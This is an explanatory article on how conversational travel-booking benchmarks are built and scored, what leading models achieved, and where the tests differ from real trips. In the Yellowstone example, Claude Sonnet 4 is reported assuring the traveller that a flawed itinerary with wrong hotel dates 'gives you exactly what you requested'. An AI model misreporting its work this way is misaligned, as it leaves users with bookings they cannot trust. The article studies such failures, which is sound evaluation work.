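# Testing Travel-Booking Assistants in Conversation: What the Benchmarks Measure and Where They Depart from Real Use

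## What a travel-booking test consists of

A travel-booking test is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them) that measures how well an AI system plans or books a trip in conversation. The system being tested, called the assistant, is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. It has tools for searching flights and hotels, and sometimes also trains, restaurants or hiking permits, and it talks to a traveller who reveals requirements gradually. In most of these tests, a second language model, called the simulated user, plays the traveller by following written instructions that the assistant cannot see.

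Companies and universities have published such tests since 2024. A simulated user is practical because it can hold hundreds of conversations with every new assistant, each starting from exactly the same instructions. But a good score mainly shows that the assistant can serve a language model playing a traveller. Whether it also shows that the assistant is useful to people arranging real trips depends a good deal on the details of the test.

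### A trip to Seattle

In an invented example, a traveller in New York wants three nights in Seattle at the lowest total price. She can spend at most $860, must arrive by 18:00, and needs a hotel with free cancellation. These requirements are hard constraints, so a trip that breaks even one of them fails, however good the rest is. The wish for a low price is a preference, which serves only to rank the trips that meet all the constraints. She can choose from three flights and three hotels, which makes nine combinations. The hotel prices cover the whole stay.

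| | H1: $510, free cancellation | H2: $420, no free cancellation | H3: $555, free cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1: $280, arrives 16:30 | **$790, feasible** | $700, cannot cancel | **$835, feasible** |
| F2: $210, arrives 20:10 | $720, too late | $630, too late, cannot cancel | $765, too late |
| F3: $340, arrives 13:00 | **$850, feasible** | $760, cannot cancel | $895, over budget |

Three of the nine trips are feasible, which means they meet every hard constraint. They cost $790, $835 and $850, so the right answer is F1 with H1. An assistant that picked the cheapest flight and the cheapest hotel would book a $630 trip that fails both the arrival-time and cancellation requirements. Choosing the flight and hotel separately can also fail because whether a flight is acceptable may depend on the hotel. F3 is fine with H1 but too expensive with H3.

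Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, a test about trips to US national parks, treat this kind of problem as constrained optimisation:

minimise f(x) over all trips x, subject to gᵢ(x) = cᵢ and hⱼ(x) ≥ dⱼ

In the Seattle case x is a pair of one flight and one hotel, and f(x) is the total price. Free cancellation is an equality, since a hotel either offers it or does not. The budget and the arrival time are inequalities, because the money left over and the minutes to spare before 18:00 must both be at least zero. The problem is trivial once it is written out in full, but in a conversation the assistant starts without f, the constraints or a list of possible trips. It has to get f and the constraints from the traveller and the list from its tools, and as Qin and colleagues point out, the traveller may add or revise constraints partway through.

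### The loop, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets out in full the procedure that later tests largely share. It is a customer-service test from the company Sierra, with one set of airline tasks and one set of retail tasks. Each task starts with a text that only the simulated user receives. The text gives the traveller's identity, aims and preferences, and sometimes a mood. One retail instruction describes a customer who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The assistant receives descriptions of its tools and the airline's rules on baggage, changes and refunds. Neither side can look into the booking database directly.

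The simulated user speaks first. In the Seattle case, it might ask for a cheap three-night trip and mention its arrival time and cancellation requirements only when the assistant asks about them or proposes an option that violates them. Stating requirements over several turns instead of all at the start is called gradual disclosure.

Between messages, the assistant makes tool calls, which are structured requests to a program. For example, it can send a flight search with an origin, a destination and a date, and the program returns a list of matching flights. The simulated user sees only the assistant's messages. The data and tools are in a sandbox, a closed copy that gives every assistant the same flights at the same prices, no matter what day the test runs.

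Yao and colleagues distinguish the deterministic database, where the same call in the same state always gives the same result, from the simulated user, whose words a language model picks partly at random. Two runs of one task therefore produce different conversations, and an assistant may pass one and fail the other.

Suppose the assistant searches and proposes F2 with H2 for $630. The simulated user replies that the flight arrives too late. The assistant switches to F1, which brings the total to $700, and only then does the user mention that the hotel must allow free cancellation. The assistant switches to H1, for a total of $790. A more careful assistant would have asked about arrival times and cancellation before searching. If the assistant had chosen H3 instead, for a total of $835, the traveller might have accepted without learning that she had overpaid by $45.

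The conversation ends when the simulated user sends a stop signal or the two sides reach a limit on turns. Some tests require only a proposal from the assistant, while τ-bench requires it to make the booking. *CRAB-Bench* (2026), which includes trip booking, also gives the simulated user tools, so that it can look up its payment cards and approve a charge. Otherwise the arrangement has changed little. In *T1-Bench* (2026), one language model still voices the customer's goals and another searches, books and cancels.

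Then a scorer compares the outcome with a reference. τ-bench uses an end-state check, in which a program compares the booking database after the conversation with a stored correct version. Qin and colleagues report an optimality rate, the share of tasks in which the proposed trip ranks near the top of all feasible trips. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test TravelBench and scores most of its tasks with a model judge, a language model that grades the conversation against written criteria. Because results vary from run to run, Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. In the Seattle example, a scorer that checks only whether a trip is feasible accepts F1 with H3 at $835, but an end-state check with F1 and H1 as the stored answer rejects it.

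### Why travel

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of multi-day itineraries, gives some of the reasons for testing assistants on travel. Planning a trip involves many decisions that depend on each other, and the plan has to satisfy constraints that people don't bother to state, such as the need for transport between cities. The planner also has to find the necessary information. Yet most people can do all this with the right tools and enough time. The graduate students who wrote the reference plans needed about 12 minutes for each.

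One choice can restrict several others. In the hardest COMPASS tasks, the traveller wants a hiking permit that is available only on certain days. The permit determines the travel dates, which then limit the available flights and hotel rooms.

Search is also demanding, because an assistant cannot read everything. The COMPASS database has more than 100,000 hotel offers, and each tool call returns a small portion of them. The results also accumulate in the text the model has to process. *TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its longest conversations involve over 150 tool calls and more than 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

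Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *UserBench* that people start a request before they have worked out what they want, develop their aims as they talk, and often hint at a wish instead of stating it. In the benchmark, a simulated user who prefers direct flights may say only that it keeps a packed schedule and likes to minimise transit time. This account of how people make requests seems plausible for travel, though it is based on general research on human communication, not on records of people booking trips.

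Researchers also choose travel for practical reasons. Yao and colleagues picked airlines and shops partly because flights, prices and products are easy to invent and common sense is enough to write believable rules for them. Prices and arrival times are numbers, which a program can check. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that travel is one convenient case of a general skill, and that scheduling or shopping would serve the same purpose. A researcher who mainly wants to measure search and planning has less reason to care whether the simulated traveller resembles a real one.

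### From recorded dialogues to live conversations

Dialogues in which the traveller has a goal hidden from the clerk predate large language models. The ATIS corpus of 1990 already contained conversations between clients and an airline help-desk operator. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,438 typed dialogues between people on topics such as hotels, trains and restaurants. One crowd worker had a goal, such as booking a four-star hotel with free wifi in the centre of Cambridge for three people and five nights, and another played the clerk, with access to a database. The goal was already disclosed gradually, appearing on the first worker's screen a piece at a time, but the stated reason was to avoid overloading the worker with information. Some goals were impossible at first, and the worker received an alternative after the clerk reported that nothing matched. Researchers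 could use the recorded dialogues to test how well a system interpreted or continued a conversation, but a recorded traveller cannot react to anything new.

TravelPlanner dropped the conversation. The assistant receives one request with everything in it, searches, and returns a plan for three, five or seven days. GPT-4 did best of the models that Xie and colleagues tried on their 1,225 requests, with a success rate of 0.6%. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) then had a language model translate each request into code for a constraint solver, a program that searches systematically for a combination that satisfies every condition or proves that none exists. Together, the model and solver solved 93.9% of the test requests, while OpenAI's o1-preview alone solved 10%, even when given the necessary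 information. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) reached 99.9% without a solver by having models generate many candidate plans and improve them over successive rounds. Cheng and colleagues attribute this rapid progress to relatively simple tasks and constraints. It also helped that every request was complete. A solver that knew only that the Seattle traveller wanted a low price would return the $630 trip, which meets that condition but not the traveller's other needs.

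The conversational tests include a traveller who talks with the assistant. τ-bench came first, in June 2024, and its airline tasks are still in use. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, uses 50 cases from its successor, τ²-bench. UserBench added travellers who hint at what they want, and COMPASS asked for the best trip instead of any acceptable one. TravelBench took its requests from the logs of Amap, Alibaba's map service. (*TREK* (2026) notes that an unrelated work has the same name.) In TRIP-Bench, the simulated user may withdraw a requirement, return to an earlier plan or ask to merge two plans. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the assistant keeps to earlier requirements as new ones arrive, and whether the resulting trip would exhaust the traveller.

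| Test | Year | Builder | Number of tasks | Who plays the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | 2024 | Yao and colleagues, Sierra | 50 | GPT-4 |
| UserBench | 2025 | Qian and colleagues, Salesforce and University of Illinois | 471 | GPT-4o |
| COMPASS | 2025 | Qin and colleagues, Apple and several universities | 281 | GPT-5 |
| TravelBench | 2025 | Cheng and colleagues, Amap and Renmin University | 1,100, of which 500 conversational | GPT-4.1 |
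| TRIP-Bench | 2026 | Shen and colleagues, Meituan and Fudan University | about 400 (inferred) | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Trip+ | 2026 | Chen and colleagues, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Tencent | 153 conversations with 570 user turns | Nobody live; the messages exist in advance |

Qian and colleagues report 417 test scenarios in their text, but their breakdown of 118 easy, 201 medium and 152 hard scenarios adds up to 471. The count for TRIP-Bench is inferred from its overall scores, which can be reproduced exactly if the easy and middle sets have 100 tasks each and the four hard sets have 50 each.

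The tasks also differ widely. A task in τ-bench may be a single change to a reservation, and one in TRIP-Bench may be a ten-day tour of three cities, so a success rate of 50% on one is a poor guide to performance on the other. Trip+ sends every assistant the same scripted messages, which removes one source of chance but means the traveller cannot object to a bad proposal or answer a question that the script does not cover. Language models play the traveller only after the itinerary is finished, when they go through it activity by activity and rate how tiring or rushed it would feel.

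## Where the requests, flights and hotels come from

A test needs travellers' requests and a supply of flights and hotels to answer them with. Live booking sites would be the most realistic supply, but their prices and vacancies change all the time, so two assistants tested an hour apart would face different problems, and a stored correct answer would soon be wrong. Most builders therefore use fixed data, which they get by inventing the options, copying real listings once, or recording the replies of live search tools.

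### Inventing, copying and recording

Inventing the data gives benchmark builders the most control. *TREK* has a sandbox of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities, all generated by a script. Only the list of cities and airports is real. Because the builders know every price, they can calculate the cost C of the cheapest plan that meets a request and set the budget at C × u. In half of the solvable tasks, u is between 1.02 and 1.10, and in the other half it is between 1.35 and 1.80. The Seattle trip, with a budget of $860 and a cheapest feasible price of $790, would belong to the half with tighter budgets (u ≈ 1.09). In another 89 tasks, the budget is at least 8% below C, so the right response is to refuse. Every task has a stored answer that earns full marks, so an unfair task can't explain a low score.

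An invented world is limited to what its builders thought of. TREK's flight search takes two cities but no date, and each hotel has a single nightly price. TREK therefore can't include a traveller who could save $100 by flying on Tuesday instead of Friday.

UserBench controls the options even more closely. Qian and colleagues prepare a set of options for each task, and a search returns that set if its arguments match the stored ones and nothing otherwise. In *AcCoRD* (2026), which builds on UserBench's tasks, exactly one option in each set satisfies all the traveller's preferences, while the others satisfy some or none. This makes scoring easy, but a real search may return several suitable hotels or none.

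Copied listings at least describe real hotels. *PriceBench* (2026), which measures how price, quality and brand sway an assistant's choice, uses 179 New York hotels from Booking.com, Expedia, KAYAK and TripAdvisor, at $45 to $1,650 a night. Each hotel keeps its star rating, neighbourhood, chain and amenities, but its other six attributes change at random each time it appears, so that researchers can tell which attribute swayed the assistant. Copied listings also go out of date. Chen and colleagues describe the prices in Trip+ as reference costs, "not live inventory or fares".

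The third method, recording, keeps the format and content of a real search service, but only for searches that somebody has already made. TravelBench uses recording and also takes its requests from real people.

### How TravelBench chose its requests

Cheng and colleagues presented TravelBench at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, as a benchmark for "truly real-world travel planning". Its source data fits this description better than that of most tests. The requests come from the map service Amap's logs from August to November 2025, and about 5,000 remained after a first round of filtering and deduplication. The assistant receives each request in its original wording, even when it is garbled. For example, one driver on the way to a train station writes "my car no power, I go charge a bit ah".

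Many of the requests in TravelBench have little to do with booking a trip. People ask for restaurants, charging stations, routes and comparisons between them, and itinerary planning is only a subcategory. The benchmark is therefore evidence about users of a map app, who may want different things from people buying flights and hotel stays.

Cheng and colleagues then reduced the 5,000 requests to 1,100 tasks:

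1. Three models, GPT-5.1, Qwen-Plus and Qwen3-235B, judged whether an assistant could carry out each request with the ten available tools. A request that all three rejected became a candidate for the unsolvable set, from which people removed ambiguous cases to leave 100. A request that only one or two models rejected dropped out altogether.
2. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash each played the assistant three times on every remaining request. If the assistant asked the user a question in all six runs, the request counted as multi-turn. If it answered without asking in at least four runs, the request counted as single-turn. Requests with one to three such runs dropped out.
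3. An algorithm ranked the requests by diversity, repeatedly picking the one least similar to those it had already picked. The top 500 single-turn and top 500 multi-turn requests became tasks.

The third step covers unusual requests well but discards information about how common each request is. If a thousand drivers ask for the nearest charging station and one asks for a restaurant halfway between three friends' homes, each kind of request might supply one task. A score of 75 on TravelBench therefore doesn't show what share of Amap's users would get a good answer. Cheng and colleagues say that the broad categories largely keep their original proportions, which helps somewhat but doesn't restore the frequencies within each category. They also argue that the tasks match real requests in difficulty, which they estimate from the number of tool calls, but they give no separate measurement of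 real requests for comparison.

The second step uses two models' usual behavior to determine which requests need a question. Cheng and colleagues prefer this to a rule written in advance because it reflects how assistants behave. But it removes the requests on which the models behaved inconsistently, which are the ones where an assistant has to judge whether a question is worth the user's time. The first step similarly removes the requests whose feasibility is debatable.

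Even the clear cases were hard for the assistants. Qwen3-235B rejected all 100 unsolvable requests when asked to label them, but recognised only 52% of them when it worked as the assistant. GPT-5.1, another of the labellers, recognised 80% as the assistant. The assistants were told to say so as soon as they found they could not complete a request, so a lack of permission to refuse does not explain the gap. Labelling may have been easier because the prompt asked only for this judgement and gave worked examples, while the assistant also had to work on the request.

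Whether a request counts as unsolvable also depends on the tools. The labelling prompt lists booking a hotel in Shanghai as an example of a request that fails for lack of a tool, and none of TravelBench's ten tools can book anything. An assistant gets the point for such a request if it declines.

Cheng and colleagues had three people check 100 requests from each set. The majority agreed with the label for 97 of the unsolvable requests, 97 of the single-turn requests and 95 of the multi-turn requests. This is good evidence that the labels are right, but it is weaker than it looks because the doubtful requests had already been removed. The check also doesn't test whether the selected requests resemble Amap's traffic.

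The traveller behind each multi-turn request is partly real and partly invented too. Qwen-Plus turned a user's recorded preferences, such as those about hotels, food and transport, into general descriptions without identifying details, and people checked all 500 profiles. The same model then made up attributes such as gender, family structure and lifestyle.

### Recorded replies and invented ones

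Five of TravelBench's tools search maps and plan routes, two report the weather, and the other three search Chinese domestic flights, trains and the web. There is no separate hotel tool, so the assistant finds hotels through the general place search, as it would find a restaurant or a hospital.

Cheng and colleagues recorded the replies by having several models work on the tasks with the live tools. They saved about 200,000 calls, each with its reply. During a test, an assistant that makes a saved call gets the saved reply. The call must match exactly, so a search for "Beijing City" misses an entry for "Beijing". If no saved call matches, a program finds the eight most similar ones, and GPT-4.1 writes a new reply modelled on them.

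Misses are very common, as the figures for four assistants show:

| Assistant | Calls with a saved reply, multi-turn | Calls with a saved reply, single-turn | Overall score in the sandbox | Overall score with live tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 41% | 75.04 | 74.93 |
| Qwen-Plus | 29% | 59% | 76.29 | 76.53 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 47% | 61% | 62.16 | 61.88 |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 23% | 56% | 55.32 | 55.01 |

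GPT-5.1 made 4,503 calls in the multi-turn tasks, and about 3,460 of them had no saved reply. So for all four assistants, a language model invented most of the tool replies in these tasks. An invented reply may name a real hotel or a fictional one, and the eight examples are the only thing keeping its prices in line with the recorded ones.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the sandbox is reliable because scores barely change when the assistants use the live tools instead. It does seem reliable for comparing assistants, but the similar scores don't show that the invented replies are accurate. A model judge grades most of the tasks, and it mainly checks whether the assistant understood the request and reported the tools' replies faithfully. An assistant that recommends a nonexistent hotel from those replies could therefore score as well as one that recommends a real hotel. A third of the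 overall score also comes from the unsolvable requests, where the tools' replies matter little.

### What stands still in a frozen world

In the Seattle example, the traveller might take an hour to think about the $790 trip. If the last room at H1 sells during that hour, the only feasible trip left is F1 with H3, at $835. If the F1 fare then rises by $30, that trip costs $865 and nothing fits her budget. A good assistant would warn her that the offer may not last and would check the price again before booking, but in a frozen sandbox, where prices and availability never change, doing either wastes a turn.

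Some tests add limited disruptions. Trip+ includes closures and changes in availability, but they are scripted in advance. UserBench has an optional setting that corrupts a chosen share of search results to imitate faulty tools. Two tests from 2026 go further, reproducing particular difficulties of real search.

*WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, takes its opening hours, ticket prices and entry times from the official websites of venues in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. Its typical visit lengths and queuing times come from travel platforms. GPT-5.2 wrote about 2,000 web pages from these facts, and people reviewed the pages. The assistant sees the pages as screenshots, so it has to notice that a greyed-out entry time is sold out. A museum's entry times may be on one page and the recommended length of a visit on another.

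Each of the 150 tasks asks for an itinerary in which the activities fit together. If activity i ends at fᵢ, the journey to activity j takes τᵢⱼ, and the traveller has to arrive δⱼ early for security or queues, then j can start no earlier than

sⱼ ≥ fᵢ + τᵢⱼ + δⱼ

Wang and colleagues used real venues with artificial availability. To make the tasks harder, they blocked time slots and changed the number of remaining tickets, often until only one valid itinerary was left. Itineraries must also allow for travel and queues, so a museum visit that ends at 12:00, followed by a 20-minute journey and a 15-minute queue, rules out a 12:30 tour.

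GPT-5.2 did best of the ten models. It produced a feasible itinerary for 49 of the 150 tasks when the tools returned text, and for 29 when they returned screenshots. Reading web pages makes the job harder, but most of the failures occur even with text. Five people with graduate-level education reached 78% on a sample of 30 tasks. On another 30 tasks with many fixed entry times, GPT-5.2 solved 11 whether or not it was given every time, duration and slot in a tidy list. These models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best assistants can do now, though the comparison between conditions is more likely to hold.

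*WorldTravel* has no flight search and no conversation, and its pages never change during a task. The assistant requests each screenshot through a tool, so it never has to log in, fill in a form or dismiss a pop-up.

*TREK* reproduces the strictness of a commercial search service. Its tools reject any call that lacks a required field and return an error message. The assistant has to interpret that message and can make at most 15 paid calls. A third of the 800 tasks are impossible because a named hotel, attraction or car type doesn't exist, no direct flight serves a required leg, or the budget is too low. GPT-5.6, the best of 15 models, refused 97% of these for the right reason, but it produced a fully correct plan for only 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks. The median model did so for 6.6%.

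GPT-5.6's low score of 46.2% comes mainly from plans that lack the facilities TREK requires for particular travellers. Each request may mention one or more of 13 types of traveller, such as "business travelers" or "with pets", and TREK has a fixed list of facilities for each type. GPT-5.6 failed this requirement in 53.7% of the tasks where it applied, while its next most common failure, an impossible same-day schedule, occurred in 13.3%. Some of the lists are sensible, like lifts and grab bars in hotels for elderly travellers. Others are harder to defend. For a business traveller, at least one of the attractions in each city must have high-speed Wi-Fi, which few human travel agents would think to check. TREK's builders acknowledge that they chose the facilities so that a program could check them. Part of the gap between 46.2% and a perfect score may therefore reflect disagreement with the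 lists rather than poor planning. TREK does not model changing fares or vacancies.

The alternative to a frozen environment is to use live websites. *ClawBench* (2026) has 153 everyday online tasks on 144 live websites, with logins, form validation and defences against bots. Sites like these can stop an assistant before it starts planning. In *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026), agents from 2024 and 2025 had low success rates on a set of booking tasks, and on several websites they completed none. Even an assistant that reaches the right page may not be able to complete the booking. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes one that has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. It can open and read the rate page, but the page lacks the information it needs to decide.

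Using live sites makes scoring less certain. Testers can't control what a site will offer, so a program can't simply compare the result with a stored answer. According to *WAREX* (2025), this is why WebVoyager, an earlier test on live sites, uses a language model to score results. ClawBench also relies on an AI judge.

### Recommending a trip and booking one

In most of the tests above, the assistant names an option or submits a plan, and no reservation changes. In AcCoRD, "booking" an option means choosing the right one from the pool. In other tests, the assistant must change a record, and the test checks what it changed.

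| Test | Where the options come from | How a task ends |
|---|---|---|
| UserBench | Prepared for each task | Recommended options |
| TravelBench | Recorded replies, with invented ones after a miss | An answer to the user |
| Trip+ | A fixed snapshot | An itinerary |
| WorldTravel | Real venue facts on generated pages | An itinerary |
| TREK | Invented by a script | A plan or a refusal |
| τ-bench, airline | Invented | A changed reservation |
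| AGIBenchmark | Invented | A changed record, in half of the task types |
| ClawBench | Live websites | A final action that the test blocks |

A recommendation is often all a traveller needs, and according to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, at least one large assistant went back to sending buyers to the merchant's own checkout in March 2026. But a test of recommendations can't detect booking errors, such as paying twice for the same room or telling the traveller she has a ticket when the payment failed.

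*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of failure directly. Its 24 task types include rail trips, refunds, invoices and software repairs, and 12 require the assistant to change a record. In one condition, the first attempt at the change returns an unclear status. The change has gone through in half of these runs, and the assistant can find out whether it has by looking up the record.

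Fifteen open-weight models each attempted all 12 types. They completed 70 of 180 runs when the status was clear, 67 when it was unclear but the change had gone through, and 14 when it was unclear and the change had not gone through. Many assistants probably carried on regardless, which is harmless if the booking exists but otherwise leaves the traveller without one. The logs support this explanation. In 235 of the 310 runs where the unclear status appeared, the assistant neither successfully looked up the record nor successfully repeated the operation.

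These figures cover all 12 types of task, so they don't measure how often travel booking fails, and the strongest commercial models were not tested. But they show that an assistant can pick the right train and still leave the traveller without a ticket. Even here, the mistake has no real consequences because the rail company and its passengers are fictional. ClawBench comes closer to a real purchase, but it has to stop the assistant just before the order is placed.

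## Searching flights and hotels for the best trip

An assistant can make every tool call correctly and still recommend a trip that costs far more than necessary. COMPASS, the national-parks test whose formula we used in the Seattle example, measures how often this happens. Qin and colleagues published the paper in October 2025 and revised it in April 2026 to include newer models.

### The tasks

A trip x in COMPASS consists of a hotel offer, and in the harder tasks also a flight and a park permit. If F is the set of feasible trips, f the traveller's objective and x′ the assistant's final proposal, then

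feasibility rate = share of tasks in which x′ is in F

optimality rate at A% = share of tasks in which x′ ranks in the best A% of F under f

Qin and colleagues mostly set A to 5 or 10. With A at 10, if 400 trips are feasible and the traveller wants the lowest price, a proposal must be among the 40 cheapest to count as near-optimal. They treat feasibility as a first stage and consider a task solved only if the proposal is near-optimal.

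The 281 tasks come in three levels: 142 need only a hotel, 69 a hotel and a flight, and 70 a hotel, a flight and a permit. Most have seven or eight hard constraints, including basic ones such as location, dates, number of guests and budget.

The objective is always something a program can calculate. In 154 tasks it is a single quantity, usually price but sometimes the review score, the number of reviews or the distance. In the other 127, the traveller has a wish list of features, most often eight, such as a direct flight or a hotel that takes pets, and the best trip is the one that has the most of them. Every feature has the same weight, so a pool counts as much as a direct flight.

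### The listings and the stored answers

The offers come from Booking.com, which Qin and colleagues queried for August 2025. The database covers 20 parks and has more than 67,000 flight offers and 50 kinds of permit, besides the 100,000-odd hotel offers. The builders collected at most 20 hotels for each park, but each hotel has many offers because every combination of date, room type and cancellation policy is a separate one. An assistant looking for the cheapest stay therefore has to compare many dates and rooms at a small number of hotels.

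The data has some patterns that an invented database could easily lack. Rooms cost more from Friday to Sunday, when fewer are available, and some parks have hardly any hotels with four stars or more. But the builders requested prices one night at a time, so the data probably leaves out hotels that refuse single-night stays at weekends, as well as discounts for longer stays.

The assistant has 18 tools for searching for hotels, airports, flights and permits, looking up details, calculating driving distances, doing arithmetic, keeping notes, and checking that a recommended offer exists. These checks prevent the assistant from recommending an invented hotel. A flight search needs an origin, destination, departure date and return date. It can also take filters, such as a maximum price, but it cannot cover a whole month at once.

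Qin and colleagues find the right answers without these tools. They turn each hard constraint into a database filter, list every combination of offers, remove those that fail a filter and calculate f for the rest. This gives them the complete feasible set, so they can look up the exact rank of any proposal in it. The scoring is a little generous on the hotel-only tasks, because an assistant may recommend several offers and the best one counts.

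### Feasible trips and near-optimal ones

In the April 2026 version, Qin and colleagues report that models reach roughly 70 to 90% feasibility but only about 20 to 60% optimality. The models include GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all of which have since been superseded. The feasibility range applies to the closed models. The results section gives 20 to 50% optimality for those models, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 57% in the top tenth.

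The October 2025 version gives results for each level. In this table, the first figure is the feasibility rate and the second is the optimality rate at 10%.

| Assistant | Hotel | Hotel and flight | Hotel, flight and permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.5% / 77.5% | 89.9% / 56.5% | 74.3% / 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.4% / 63.4% | 68.1% / 27.5% | 54.3% / 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% / 52.1% | 41.2% / 29.4% | 50.0% / 30.0% |
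| Qwen3-32B | 78.0% / 46.8% | 17.4% / 4.3% | 2.9% / 2.9% |

Qwen3-32B did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro when it only had to find a hotel, but it almost never produced a feasible trip with a permit. A test limited to hotels would not have shown this difference. The overall figures in this version give each level equal weight, although half the tasks are hotel-only. GPT-5's overall optimality rate at 5% is 50.6% by this method, but would be about 55% if every task counted equally.

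Some gap between the two rates is unavoidable, because a near-optimal trip must also be feasible. An assistant that picked feasible trips at random would have a feasibility rate of 100% and an optimality rate of roughly 10%. The share of feasible proposals that are also near-optimal is therefore more informative. For GPT-5, this share falls from 80% on hotel tasks to 63% with a flight and 54% with a permit. On harder tasks, GPT-5 breaks more constraints, and even when it meets them all, it is more likely to miss the better trips.

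### How much to search, and where

One COMPASS task shows why the better trips are easy to miss. A traveller wants the cheapest flight and hotel from New York's JFK airport to Yellowstone for five days and four nights, any time in August 2025, for at most $2,200. A five-day trip within August can start on any of 27 days. The assistants' searches include three airports near the park: Bozeman, Jackson and Cody. Checking every start date for each airport would take 81 flight searches, and checking one town's hotels for the same dates would take another 27.

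Qin and colleagues gave this task to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and asked both to explain their reasoning. GPT-5 looked up days of the week, searched flights to more than one airport and sampled dates from early, middle and late August. It favoured trips from Tuesday to Saturday because it expected midweek travel to be cheaper, and in this database midweek travel is cheaper on average. It told the traveller about this assumption, so she could have objected. But it searched only for hotels with free cancellation, which she had not asked for, and this may have excluded cheaper rooms.

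Claude Sonnet 4 searched for flights to Cody on two pairs of dates, 5 to 10 August and 12 to 17 August, and gave no reason for choosing them. It then searched for a hotel from 5 to 9 August and added the flight and hotel prices together. The traveller would have had no room on her last night, and her trip would have lasted six days instead of five. The assistant still told her that the itinerary "gives you exactly what you requested". This is a single task, chosen as an illustration, so it can't show how often either model plans this way.

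The example also shows the difference between search effort (the number of searches an assistant makes) and search yield (the number of different suitable offers it finds). Ten searches for the same week with slightly different filters take as much effort as ten searches spread over the month, but will probably find fewer new offers. A badly chosen filter also lowers the yield without causing an error message.

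In COMPASS, success correlates strongly with how much information an assistant gathers, and Qin and colleagues conclude that insufficient exploration is the main limitation. The correlation alone can't establish this, since a stronger model may both search more and reason better about the results. The October version has more direct evidence. For each task, the builders calculated how many searches would guarantee finding the best trip. Finding a hotel for fixed dates may take one search, while finding the cheapest August weekend in Yosemite takes four. Among GPT-5's feasible proposals, the share in the top 5% fell from over 80% on tasks that needed one search to around 60% on tasks that needed more than five. The other models also did worse as the number of searches needed rose.

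Qin and colleagues rule out faulty tool calls as the main cause, writing that frontier models use the tools with an error rate below 1%. Their own table supports this only for the Claude models:

| Assistant | Tool errors |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.51% |
| GPT-5 | 1.45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.85% |

If these are errors per call, GPT-5 would make at least one error in about a third of 30-call conversations. Such errors still seem too rare to explain most of the gap, especially since an assistant can often repeat a failed call. This argument is much weaker for Qwen3-32B. A low error rate also doesn't show that the searches were well chosen. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's hotel search for Yellowstone was a valid call with the wrong checkout date.

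### Enough information and still the wrong choice

More searching helps only if the assistant can work out the best choice from what it finds. Searching and choosing are hard to separate in COMPASS, but *AlgoWorlds* (Xu, Wang and Meng, 2026) measures them separately. Its 240 tasks cover routing, scheduling and similar problems. None involves travel booking or a conversation, but the assistant faces the same kind of difficulty because it has to uncover a hidden problem through tool calls and then submit one decision. Each call uses up part of a budget that is large enough to gather everything the assistant needs but too small to look up everything. Two independent programs confirm that each problem has exactly one best answer.

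The models are newer than those in COMPASS, and the gap between how often they give a feasible answer and how often they give the best one is larger. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a feasible answer in 96% of runs and the best answer in 38.6%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 97.5% and 38.2%. The best-answer rates are not comparable with COMPASS's optimality rates, since only the single best answer counts here.

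GPT-5.6 Sol gathered enough information to determine the best answer in 90% of its runs, but gave that answer in 42% of those runs. The two models each had enough information in about 85% of the runs where they missed the best answer. In one routing task, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a route with a shorter travel time than the best one but much higher charges for changing lines, so the total cost was 63.3% higher.

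Insufficient exploration therefore does not explain poor choices in general, although it may still explain them in many COMPASS tasks. Once an assistant has every price for the Yellowstone trip, it only has to add the flight and hotel prices for each start date and compare the totals. Most AlgoWorlds problems are harder to solve even with all the information, because each choice changes how good other options are. Results also vary widely by type of problem. GPT-5.6 Sol found the best answer in every run when it had to cover a list of requirements at the lowest price, but in only 1.4% of runs when it had to arrange machines in a row. Tours of several cities may be closer to the harder problems, since the order of the cities affects both the fares and the hotel dates.

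Spending more money on the model does not reliably help either. In *TREK*, whose tasks require complete trip plans, accuracy did not rise consistently with cost across the 15 models. Reasoning did not help in the one pair of models that allowed the comparison.

### Letting the assistant write code

Qin and colleagues also let some models write Python scripts that call the search tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6's optimality rate at 10% then rose from 57% to 66%.

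For the Yellowstone trip, a script could search every combination of the 27 start dates and three airports, add the cheapest suitable hotel to each fare and print the ten lowest totals. This helps with both difficulties above, because the script doesn't stop at the first acceptable week and the model reads ten lines instead of the replies to 108 searches. The script also does the arithmetic reliably.

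But the model still has to understand the task to write a useful script. It must learn what each tool returns and whether a price is per night or for the whole stay. If it wrongly adds a free-cancellation filter, the script will apply the filter to every date. Even with code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the top tenth in about a third of the tasks. Qin and colleagues add that their tools return clean, structured data, and that this approach would be considerably harder on real websites, which are messier.

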